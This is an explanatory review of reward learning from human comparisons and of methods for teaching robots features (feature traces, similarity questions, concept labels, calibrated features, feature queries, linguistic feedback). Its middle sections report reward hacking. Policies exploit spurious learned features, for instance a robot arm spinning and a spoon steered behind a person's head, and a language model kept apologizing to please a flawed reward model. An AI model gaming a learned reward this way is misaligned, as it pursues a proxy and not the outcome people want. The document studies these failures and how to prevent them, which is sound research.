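An engineer who wants to read a network's features faces a further problem, which more comparisons cannot solve. Let A be any invertible square matrix with one row and one column per feature. Replace the features φ by φ′ = Aφ, and the weights w by w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. Then for every state

w′ · φ′ = ((A⁻¹)ᵀw)ᵀ(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ = w · φ

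Both versions give every state the same reward, so they also give every trajectory the same reward and every answer the same probability. No set of comparisons, however large, can distinguish them.

The mug example shows how misleading this can be. The features were uprightness (φ₁) and distance to the laptop (φ₂), with weights (2, 1). If the new features are uprightness plus distance, and distance alone, the matching weights are (2, −1), because 2(φ₁ + φ₂) − φ₂ = 2φ₁ + φ₂.

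| Movement | Old features | Reward with w = (2, 1) | New features | Reward with w′ = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.0, 1.4) | 7.4 | (4.4, 1.4) | 7.4 |
| B | (2.5, 1.9) | 6.9 | (4.4, 1.9) | 6.9 |

Distance to the laptop is the same measurement in both versions, but its weight has changed sign. With the new features, the movements differ only in this distance, so the person seems to have chosen A because it passes closer to the laptop, even though she wants the mug kept away from it.

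A weight in a learned model can therefore be interpreted only together with the other features, and there is no reason to expect an individual unit in the last layer to match anything a person would name. Hand-written features remove part of the ambiguity by fixing some of the functions in advance, but the learned feature can still include parts of them. Subtracting c times the heading feature from φ_n and adding c times w_n to the heading weight leaves the reward unchanged, provided the network can represent the new φ_n. Katz and colleagues found a similar effect for some drivers, where the learned feature favoured turning right and a high weight on the hand-written heading feature cancelled this out.

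The ambiguity also affects uncertainty estimates. Bayesian REX requires w to have length 1, but a general matrix A changes that length. If pretraining happens to produce a feature on a scale ten times larger, the same prior gives that feature ten times as much influence on the reward. More data reduces the prior's effect, but with 66 comparisons and 64 features that effect is probably still large.

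Neither the reward nor its sensitivity to the raw input depends on A, so an engineer can safely ask how much the predicted reward rises when the mug tilts by one degree. Saliency maps, which are pictures of these sensitivities, helped reveal the most serious problem with learning features from comparisons.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A network can predict people's answers from a spurious feature, one that correlates with their preferences in the data but isn't a reason for them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a policy then maximizes the learned reward. The paper uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on test comparisons but produces poor behaviour. A typical reason is causal confusion, where a model relies on correlates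 instead of causes.

They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. They produced 324 trajectories per task by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert policy. They labelled all 52,326 pairs with the true reward, without errors, and gave the network all the information the true reward uses. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

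| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the poor policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy trained on the true reward, so weak optimization does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

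The Reacher arm folded up and spun quickly. High speed correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the network had learned a small positive effect of speed. Spinning raised the speed so much that this effect dominated the score.

In Feeding, the network learned the wrong reward from the spoon's position. Let x be that position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth and positive values in front of the face. The true reward falls with the spoon's distance from the mouth, as −|x| does, but the network in effect learned −x. The two are identical while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the training trajectories. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, however, −|x| is −10 and −x is +10, which is higher than the 0 for a spoon at the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

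Test comparisons cannot reveal such an error if they come from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the problem as a change of distribution. The reward model learns from behaviour in one distribution, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward produces behaviour from another, where cases that were rare or absent in the training data can become common.

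### What made it worse

Tien and colleagues varied the set-up to see which conditions mattered.

Inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles, did the most visible harm in Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to their number. Removing such inputs did not help in Feeding, because the misused input there did affect the true reward.

Small amounts of label noise also made the policies worse. Simulated people who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of pairs, but the resulting policies were far worse than those from perfect labels, even though the reward models' test accuracy was as high or higher. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent. Collecting more noisy labels seemed to make the policies worse.

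Larger networks did not reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233) but further from it on the states its policy visited (0.707 versus 0.598).

Hiding a relevant input was much more harmful. In a version of Feeding where the learned reward had produced 97.3 percent success, withholding information about the food cut success to 4.0 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without this information, so the robot failed because the missing information kept the network from learning the reward.

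The Itch Scratching task stayed unsolved even with perfect labels, every relevant input, no irrelevant inputs and a larger network. Scratching requires contact at a new point with limited force, and the network did not learn to detect this from positions and forces. Adding a ready-made feature for "scratched" raised performance sharply. Comparisons of whole movements seem to be a poor way to learn a feature this complex.

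More data helped some tasks more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent in Feeding, but only from 0 to 1.3 percent in Itch Scratching.

### How far the objection reaches

Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they show the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is. HalfCheetah, a running simulation, was a partial exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward failed in the same way, but with 52,326 it ranked the good policy above the policy trained on it, and the researchers attribute the remaining shortfall to policy training. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input. Formulas produced the labels in all these experiments, and people might make different errors.

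Two remedies failed. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training distribution made the behaviour worse, because the policy exploited the penalty as well. The researchers also ran 50 rounds of collecting ten trajectories from the current policy, labelling comparisons that included them, and continuing training. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed low. The researchers describe this as a preliminary exploration. The failure seems to conflict with the Seaquest result, where one ranked example was enough, but there Brown and colleagues only re-scored a known policy, which is a much easier test than training a new one.

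*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) named the problem "reward confusion" and connected it to agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Work from 2026 confirms that accuracy on stored comparisons poorly predicts how a reward model will behave in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, correlated negatively with how much each reward model improved the language model trained on it. Accuracy on the prompts used in that training predicted the improvement better. *CriticHack* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low loss after optimization. It also reports that a reward model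 for robot video had hidden errors in exactly the cases that optimization makes more frequent.

Real training runs can fail in the same way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing until the training collapsed.

Tests on real robots show a related weakness. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three recent reward models for robot video, one based on GPT-5, with people's scores. The models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but all three models kept raising the reward because they overweighted signs of progress.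 None of the three learned from people's comparisons of robot movements, so the results don't test that method directly. But they suggest that spurious features remain a problem with much larger networks, and on the tool-use tasks even the test accuracy was low.

### Adding what the comparisons lack

Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contain too little bad behaviour because researchers rarely record failures and often filter them out. They report that showing the GPT-5-based model videos of real failures brought its judgments closer to people's and reduced serious false positives. Similarly, in the Feeding example, a few labelled trajectories behind the head would have distinguished distance from signed distance. For language models, researchers can build pairs of answers that differ in one attribute.

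Another approach is to constrain the features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length or style. The reward is then supposed to be insensitive to the second group. But if length and quality always rise together in the data, assigning them to the right groups requires information beyond the comparisons.

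In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask the person for a reason along with her choice. In their example, every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and she always prefers the robot to pick up the large one. A network can predict all her answers from color, but it would then choose a small red box over a large blue one. The reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the feature that matters.

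Their method, ReCouPLe, turns both the task description and the reason into vectors with a fixed language model. The task vector serves as w, so only the features are learned. If v is the reason's vector, the method splits the features of each movement into a part along v and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · v / |v|²) v and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training makes the reward from φ∥ alone predict the person's choice. In one version, an extra loss term pushes the rewards from φ⊥ to be equal for the two movements, so that color cannot explain the choice. A looser version only requires the part along v to account for more of the difference than the remainder does. Fixing w and giving v a stated meaning also remove much of the freedom in the matrix A.

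Hwang and colleagues trained on data in which size and color went together, then swapped the colors. Across their tests, they report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of the methods they compared against when the data shifted, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. But the method relies on the language model to give reasons sensible vectors. The reward from φ∥ equals (φ · v)(v · w) / |v|², so if the vectors for the reason and the task are nearly at right angles, a good reason contributes almost nothing unless the network learns very large features.

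## Teaching a feature directly

Several methods for robot arms learn features separately from weights, rather than learning both from the same answers. The person first gives feedback about a feature alone, and the robot fits the weights afterwards.

### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a kind of feedback called a feature trace. In the paper's example, a robot carries a mug over a laptop and a person pushes its arm aside. If none of the robot's features can explain the push, it asks her to teach a new one. To teach closeness to the laptop, she places the gripper directly above the laptop, where the feature's value is highest, and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The feature's value falls along each of these traces.

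A trace only requires her to know which way the feature changes. The alternative, asking her for the feature's value at many positions, would take a very large number of answers, and people are unreliable at assigning such values.

The method, named FERL, turns each trace into pairs of states. In a trace of 10 states, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ordered pairs. A neural network computes the feature φ, and the chance that state s ranks above state s′ has the Bradley-Terry form, with the feature in place of the reward:

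P(s above s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

The loss for the ordered pairs is the usual one:

L_order = −Σ log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

Because the model is probabilistic, it can handle a trace in which the person's hand wobbles and briefly moves the wrong way. But 45 pairs from one trace give less information than 45 separate answers, because the orderings of the nine pairs of neighbouring states already imply the other 36.

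Ordered pairs don't show how one trace compares with another. The network could let one trace fall from 9 to 6 and another from 3 to 0 without breaking any order. FERL therefore assumes that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest, and it ties every start to every other start and every end to every other end. Ten traces give 90 ties, each of which adds a term that is smallest when the two values are equal:

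L_tie = −Σ [log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)) + log σ(φ(s′) − φ(s))]

A pair with equal values contributes 1.39 to this loss, and a pair whose values differ by 1 contributes 1.63. Training minimizes L_order + λL_tie. In a longer 2022 article, Bobu and colleagues set λ to 10 and copied each tie five times, because ties are rare in the data. Ten traces of 31 states, the average length in their experiments, give 4,650 ordered pairs. A person who can't start at the top of the range can enter a percentage for the start or the end instead.

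Comparisons alone do not determine a feature's scale, so during training the program rescales the feature by the largest and smallest outputs it has seen. This makes the weights of different features comparable. Training each feature separately keeps one feature from absorbing parts of another.

The traces don't fully determine the feature's shape. Squaring a positive feature preserves every ordering and tie, but it changes how quickly the feature falls, which matters when features are combined in a weighted sum. The person gives no information about how quickly the feature should fall, so this depends on the loss, the network and the spacing of the recorded states.

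The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. It spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the planned movement τ, which gives a corrected movement τ_H, and updates the weight:

w_new ← w_new + α(φ_new(τ_H) − φ_new(τ))

Here α is a step size. If the laptop feature adds up to 6 on the planned movement and 2 on the corrected one, a step size of 0.1 changes the weight from 0 to −0.4. The robot then plans a path that avoids the laptop. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time.

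### Traces against demonstrations

The researchers first taught six features to a real seven-joint arm by guiding it themselves. They compared each learned feature with a formula for the true one at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only four traces. A feature for passing between two objects needed more. The network learned only the rough shape of this feature when it was given 27 inputs describing the positions of the joints and objects. It learned the details when the researchers cut the inputs to the nine that mattered.

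Here too, the network often relied on spurious correlations when it received positions as well as the gripper's orientation, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. They also tried choosing the inputs automatically, by training briefly on half the traces with each set of inputs and keeping the set that better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly in about 85 percent of experiments.

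They then tested whether a taught feature leads to a better reward than demonstrations do. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. One of the known features was the mug's tilt, which had no weight in the true reward, so the robot also had to learn to ignore it. The baseline was a neural version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which received the known features and as many demonstrations as FERL received traces. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, about twice the length of the traces.

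FERL's reward was closer than the baseline's to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the baseline's did not. Movements planned with FERL's reward also scored higher under the true reward across 100 pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

The comparison is reasonably fair, because the researchers chose the demonstrations to be as informative as possible and aimed some of them at the missing feature. But it counts recorded states, which are a poor measure of a person's effort, and FERL received expert corrections in addition to the traces.

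Bobu and colleagues also tested a harder case in which the robot begins with no features. A person teaches each feature with up to ten traces, then gives one demonstration per feature to set the weights. The baseline received ten demonstrations per feature. The two methods planned equally good movements when the reward had one simple feature, but FERL did better with two or three. Teaching features separately therefore seems to help most when the robot has to learn how to trade them off.

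### What novices taught

Twelve people who didn't know the method then taught three features with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. They first watched an instruction video and practised on another feature.

Their features had errors much closer to those of expert features than to those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001). The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with twelve participants that is weak evidence that they were equally good. Participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result.

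When the robot already had the other features, FERL with one feature taught by a novice beat the baseline, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. When the robot had to build the whole reward from novice features, FERL had no reliable advantage, even though experts gave the demonstrations that set the weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the simulator partly caused this, since distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen and several participants said the mouse was the frustrating part. The researchers expected better results on a physical arm but did not test this with novices.

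The participants were 18 to 30 years old, eleven were men, and all had a technical background. The researchers also told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of its true values. A person at home would have to work out which feature her correction was about.

### Which two are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into features that they can teach one by one. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore ask people to judge similarity. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. For example, two trajectories may follow different paths but both stay low over the table and far from the laptop. If she picks those two, the robot learns that the difference between their paths doesn't matter much to her.

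A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which serves as φ(τ). The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings:

d(τ₁, τ₂) = |φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)|²

If she picks P and Q as alike and leaves out N, the loss is

max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

where α is now a margin. The loss is zero only if N is further from both P and Q than they are from each other, by at least the margin.

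Suppose the embeddings are P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 0) and N = (1, 1), and the margin is 0.5. Then d(P, Q) is 1 and d(P, N) is 2, so the first term is zero. But d(Q, N) is also 1, so the second term is 0.5. Training will pull Q towards P and push it away from N.

Once the embedding is trained, the robot freezes it and learns a reward on top of it from ordinary comparisons. Different users can share the embedding even if they want opposite things, because answering a similarity question doesn't require saying which movement is better.

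The embedding's individual numbers still don't correspond to named features, because the loss depends only on distances, which don't change when the embedding is rotated. Stretching the embedding in one direction does change the distances, so similarity answers can rule out some embeddings that preference comparisons cannot. But the amount of stretch along a feature also reflects how much that feature counts towards similarity, which people may find hard to judge without thinking about what they prefer.

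### Similarity compared with preference

The researchers compared SIRL with embeddings learned from the same number of preference questions. In one version, a single simulated person who weighted all features equally answered all the questions. In two others, 10 or 50 simulated people with different weights split the questions among themselves. The researchers also tested an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input, and an untrained network.

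The tests used a small grid world and a simulated arm for which each trajectory had 2,037 input numbers. Four features determined the true rewards in each environment. The tests measured how well a linear regression could recover these features from the embedding. They also measured how accurately a reward model built on the embedding predicted comparisons, averaged over 20 new sets of weights.

With 1,000 questions, SIRL did better than all the alternatives on both measures in both settings. With only 100, its embedding was useless for the arm, and the reward models built on it predicted no better than chance. Embeddings trained on preferences often did worse than the untrained network. Bobu and colleagues think these embeddings had picked up features that merely correlated with the training preferences, and that starting with the wrong features is worse than starting from scratch.

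Two details of the comparison favour SIRL. First, a SIRL question can give up to 1.58 bits of information because the person chooses among three possible pairs, while a preference question can give at most 1. The person also has to watch three movements instead of two, so the same number of questions takes more effort with SIRL. Second, when 50 people share 1,000 preference questions, each answers only 20, which is very little for learning 50 different rewards.

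In a user study, ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one embedding on the pooled answers. It predicted the two true features twice as well as an untrained network. Reward models built on it also predicted participants' comparisons better (p = 0.02). The advantage remained when the researchers trained the embedding without one participant's similarity answers and tested it on that participant's preferences (p = 0.04), so a new user may benefit from other people's answers.

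The improvement in predicting comparisons was much smaller than in simulation, and the study compared SIRL only with an untrained network. Some participants changed their judgments when they changed the camera angle, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had explained both features beforehand, which may have made participants' ideas of similarity more uniform than they would be at home.

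### Yes-or-no labels

FERL's network received the exact positions of the objects, but a robot in a kitchen has to work from a camera's point cloud, a set of thousands of points on the visible surfaces. Learning a feature from such inputs usually takes thousands of labelled examples. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulator to reduce the number of labels a person has to give.

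Their method has four steps:

1. The person looks at simulated scenes and labels each one 1 if the concept applies, such as "the mug is near the can", and 0 if it does not.
2. A small network learns the concept from these labels. Its inputs are the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator knows exactly.
3. The small network labels 80,000 new scenes.
4. A larger network learns from these labels to recognize the concept in point clouds, so the robot no longer needs the simulator's information.

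The choice of scenes matters because positive examples of many concepts are rare. When two objects are placed at random, one is seldom above the other. For seven of the nine concepts in the study, random scenes contained about 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones.

The method therefore combines three kinds of scene. Random scenes cover new arrangements. "Confusion" scenes bring the small network's output as close as possible to 0.5, where it is least certain. "Augmented" scenes are slightly altered copies of earlier examples with the rarer label. The network retrains after every 100 answers, which is practical only because it is small. Combining all three kinds worked best overall, and the augmented scenes helped most when there were few labels.

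With 500 labels, the point-cloud network classified at least 80 percent of test scenes correctly for most of the nine concepts, where guessing would give 50. Bobu and colleagues estimate that an expert can provide this many labels in about ten minutes. A baseline trained directly on point clouds with the person's labels eventually reached about 70 percent for the three simplest concepts. It did no better than guessing on the other six, such as whether a bowl is upright, which depend on the shapes of objects.

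As with learned rewards, optimizing a concept was harder than predicting it. The researchers searched for object positions that maximized the learned concept, and at the low end, the true concept applied in just over half of the positions found. For several concepts, the baseline succeeded barely 10 percent of the time. The search also found good positions for unfamiliar objects on a real robot arm, but it ignored collisions, so the arm sometimes bumped one object into another.

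A computer simulated all the labels in the main tests. Flipping 1 to 10 percent of them at random made the learned concepts somewhat worse, while flipping 25 percent made them much worse. Real mistakes probably won't be random. People are most likely to label borderline scenes inconsistently, and the confusion strategy selects scenes that the network scores as borderline.

A yes-or-no label also contains less detail than a trace. If a person labels mugs tilted by 5 and 20 degrees as upright, the robot can't learn from those labels that 5 degrees is better. The network's output can still vary smoothly between 0 and 1, but training on the labels does little to make it vary far from the boundary between yes and no.

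### When context changes a feature

A robot's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot and is irrelevant when it is cold. With one fixed feature for distance, the robot would need a different weight for each temperature. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose to change the feature instead and leave the weight alone. They call the result a calibrated feature:

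φ_c(s) = f(φ(s), s)

The network f takes the base feature φ and the whole state, including the stove's heat, and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features.

For example, let φ be closeness to the stove and let f multiply it by the stove's heat, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a closeness of 0.9, the result is 0 if the stove is cold and 0.9 if it is at full heat. With a weight of −2, the penalty is 0 beside the cold stove and 1.8 beside the hot one. The weight, which expresses the person's concern for safety, is the same in both cases. An engineer could write this product by hand, as with "tilt while near the laptop". The new method learns the function and which parts of the state are relevant to it.

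To teach f, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature. For laptop distance, she would choose an empty mug near the laptop over a full mug in the same place. For stove distance, she would answer "equivalent" if the stove is off in both states, however far away the robot is. Training uses the Bradley-Terry probability with φ_c in place of the reward, and a target of 0.5 for "equivalent". The "equivalent" answers get ten times the weight of the others because they teach the robot when a feature should not vary.

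The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which an arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The baselines learned a shared representation from preference questions, which were either all about one training task or divided among 10, 25 or 50. Each method then learned ten new rewards from further comparisons.

When only one feature depended on context, calibrated features were up to 15 percent more accurate than the best baseline after 5 to 10 comparisons. Overall, the researchers report that the method matched the baselines' accuracy with a tenth as many preference questions. But the feature to calibrate was known, and the robot used all 100 of its teaching questions on it, while the baseline with 50 tasks had only two questions per task. When all three features depended on context and each method had 300 teaching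 questions, calibrated features still did best, but by a smaller margin.

The learned features also had visible errors. Some still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. With a full cup, the laptop feature gave low values almost everywhere, which was right for most positions but too low at the edge of the range. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame random questions, which can miss small but important sets of states. They suggest borrowing from feature traces to collect more data within one context.

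Twelve people then taught their own preferences for how a robot should carry a utensil near a person and near a stove. They answered 100 questions per feature and rated the original feature alongside versions calibrated on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They didn't know which version was which. They rated every calibrated version above the original, and ratings rose from 25 to 50 answers, then levelled off.

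Six of the twelve participants wanted roughly the same thing for distance to a person, while the other six described five different variations. Seven agreed about the stove. Pooling answers from many people, as SIRL does, could therefore produce a feature that suits only about half of them.

### What the methods ask of people

| Method | What the person does | What the method assumes | What it cannot easily teach |
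|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Moves the arm from where a feature is strong to where it is weak, about ten times | The person knows the feature and can show it falling steadily | Abstract features such as comfort, and sudden limits |
| Similarity questions | Picks the two most similar of three movements, hundreds of times | Movements seem alike when the features that matter are alike | One chosen feature, separately from the rest |
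| Concept labels | Answers yes or no about a scene, about 500 times | A simulator records everything the concept depends on | Fine degrees of a feature |
| Calibrated features | Picks the state that better respects a named feature, 50 to 100 times | A readable base feature exists, and the state includes the context | A feature that is missing altogether |

The counts in the table don't show which method takes the least human effort. A yes-or-no label takes about a second, while a trace requires the person to think of a useful starting point and steer an arm. The studies also used different features and measures of success, so there is no direct comparison of how much a person can teach in an hour with each method.

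Traces suit a single feature that a person can point to, such as closeness to the laptop. Labels are more practical for concepts that depend on what the camera sees, because the simulator can multiply them. Similarity questions make sense when many users will share the result, since the method needs hundreds of answers, which is a lot to ask of one person. Calibration starts from an existing feature, so a robot could first learn closeness to the stove from traces and then use paired questions to learn when that closeness matters.

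Features that depend on movement are harder for three of the four methods. If a person dislikes fast motion near her face, a single position of the arm doesn't show the problem. Traces, concept labels and calibrated features all describe individual states, so the state would have to include speed. Bobu and colleagues suggest giving the concept network the positions from two successive frames, from which speed could be calculated. Similarity questions show whole movements and can in principle capture speed without this change, although none of the features in the SIRL experiments depended on speed.

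The developers of each method ran these experiments themselves, and Andreea Bobu co-authored all the papers reporting them. In the three studies with participants, the researchers told people which features to consider, so these studies show that people can teach a feature once someone has named it, but not that they can identify a missing feature on their own.

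## Asking in words which features matter

A person who prefers one movement to another can often say why, which takes less effort than recording traces or labelling scenes. The ReCouPLe method used such reasons to train a network's features. If the features already have names, a robot can also treat the reason as direct evidence about their weights.

### Which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for your preference? They call this a feature query. The person picks one feature from a list, and the model assumes that she tends to name the one that contributed most to the difference in reward. If Δ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f, then

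P(she names f) = exp(β w_f |Δ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |Δᵢ|)

where β expresses how reliably she identifies the deciding feature. The robot multiplies this probability by the Bradley-Terry probability of her choice, and updates the posterior with the product.

The second answer can resolve uncertainty that remains after the first. Suppose movement A beats movement B by one unit of uprightness and one unit of laptop distance. The chance that she chooses A is σ(w₁ + w₂), so her choice doesn't show how she would trade one feature against the other. With β at 1, the chance that she names uprightness is σ(w₁ − w₂), which depends only on that trade-off. If three candidates start out equally likely, the posterior changes as follows.

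| Candidate w | After she chooses A | After she also names uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The formula works only if more of every feature is better. If she strongly dislikes a feature, its weight is large and negative, so the model assigns that feature the lowest probability of being her answer, even when it determined her choice. Taking the absolute value of the whole product w_f Δ_f fixes this problem, and Basu and colleagues do so when they estimate β from real answers.

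They tested the method in a driving simulator with seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. In a small pilot, people's choices were much more consistent when a feature query followed each comparison, with an estimated consistency of 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone. This may be partly because the robot favored pairs of movements that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare.

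Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten new traffic scenes, they chose the car trained with feature queries over the car trained with comparisons alone 74 percent of the time. They also rated it closer to what they wanted (p < 0.001). But each feature query asked for two answers, a choice and a reason, so the study does not show whether 20 choices with reasons are better than 40 choices without them.

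People who are unsure can skip the second question. In a simulation with one set of true weights, allowing skips raised the posterior probability of those weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the robot also accounted for likely skips when choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues did not expect this, and suspect that their rule for choosing questions works badly with their model of skipping. In other methods, the person is instead told which feature to attend to before she answers.

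### What people leave unsaid

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for more detail and also draw conclusions from what people omit. In their main example, a person compares two mushrooms, first as a whole and then feature by feature: do you prefer the color of A or of B? A small network φⱼ scores the values of each feature, and training minimizes

L = (1 − λ) L_item + λ L_feature

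L_item = −Σ log σ(w · φ(A) − w · φ(B))

L_feature = −Σ log σ(φⱼ(A) − φⱼ(B))

A is the mushroom she prefers overall in L_item, and the one she prefers on feature j in L_feature. The researchers found that λ = 0.5 worked best. The weights do not appear in L_feature, so her answers about color teach the model which colors she likes, but not how much color matters relative to size. The model can learn that only from her comparisons of whole mushrooms.

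She also describes which features mattered to her choice. The method treats the others as irrelevant and swaps their values between the two mushrooms, on the assumption that she would still make the same choice. With k unmentioned features, one answer yields up to 2^k − 1 extra training pairs, or up to 31 if she mentions one feature out of six.

The researchers simulated perfect answers about mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. Feature-level questions and swapping each helped, and combining them produced an accurate reward from the fewest examples. The combination's advantage was largest when few features mattered, which makes sense because a short reason then rules out more. A second test, on choosing flights with eight features, used descriptions people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 converted each one into a list of relevant features.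 Across 20 reward functions, the combined method again learned faster than comparisons alone.

The researchers also recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who answered 30 questions each. The combined method again produced the most accurate rewards. People who answered feature by feature without describing their reasons took longer than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.03) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01). People who also gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time (p = 0.41) or frustration (p = 0.19). This is surprising, since Peng and colleagues describe this last group's task as the feature-by-feature task plus a description. With 12 people per group, the result is weak evidence that descriptions add no effort.

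### When silence misleads

A feature that the person doesn't mention may still matter to her. In the two mug movements from the start, A is 0.5 units more upright and B keeps 0.5 units further from the laptop. Her true weights are 2 for uprightness and 1 for laptop distance, so laptop distance matters to her but is outweighed. She chooses A and says "because it stays level". Swapping the laptop distances produces a pair in which A is better on both features, and she would choose A again. The new label is correct, but the pair still distorts the estimate. Because she would choose A whether it is nearer to the laptop or further away, the weights that best explain the two answers give laptop distance a weight of zero.

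A feature she takes for granted can cause a worse error. Suppose A is better by 0.2 units of uprightness and 0.6 units of laptop distance, which add 0.4 and 0.6 to its reward. She mentions only the tilt, because it seems obvious that coffee should stay away from a laptop. In the swapped pair, she is then recorded as choosing a mug that is slightly more level but passes much closer to the laptop. Her true reward for that choice is 0.2 lower than for the alternative, so the label is wrong.

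The experiments could not detect either problem. The simulated users listed every relevant feature, and the 36 participants had the reward function in front of them and had practised calculating scores from it, so they were unlikely to forget a feature or think it too obvious to mention. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask people which features were irrelevant because they considered the question redundant and thought the list could be long. Asking it for even a few pairs would test whether unmentioned features are in fact irrelevant. As a precaution, they treated an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the particular values in the pair being compared.

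### Free comments

People who teach in their own words rarely answer a set question. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one person steered a robot to collect colored shapes. The other could see how much each shape was worth and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. The researchers sorted the comments into three kinds, each of which refers to different features:

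- An evaluation, such as "good job", refers to the features of everything the robot has just collected.
- An instruction, such as "top left would have been better", refers to the features of the objects in that corner.
- A description, such as "I think yellow is bad", refers to the features it names.

Evaluations appeared in 63 percent of rounds, descriptions in 34 percent and instructions in only 6 percent.

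A standard program for detecting sentiment then gives each comment a score z, positive for praise and negative for criticism. If f lists the features the comment refers to, scaled to add up to 1, the method assumes

z = f · w + noise

The robot fits a linear regression with sentiment as the outcome and updates a posterior over the weights w after each comment. For example, "the light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment score of +13. The prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5, so this single comment moves the weight on light-blue squares from 0 to 12.7, although no object had a value above 10. The method learns quickly because it treats each comment as nearly noise-free, so a sarcastic or misread comment would distort the weights just as much.

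A "pragmatic" version of the method also treats a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as praise. After each update, it adds a strongly negative one, with a score of −30, for every feature that the comment did not refer to. This can push a feature's weight below zero, whereas swapping values pulls an unmentioned feature's weight towards zero.

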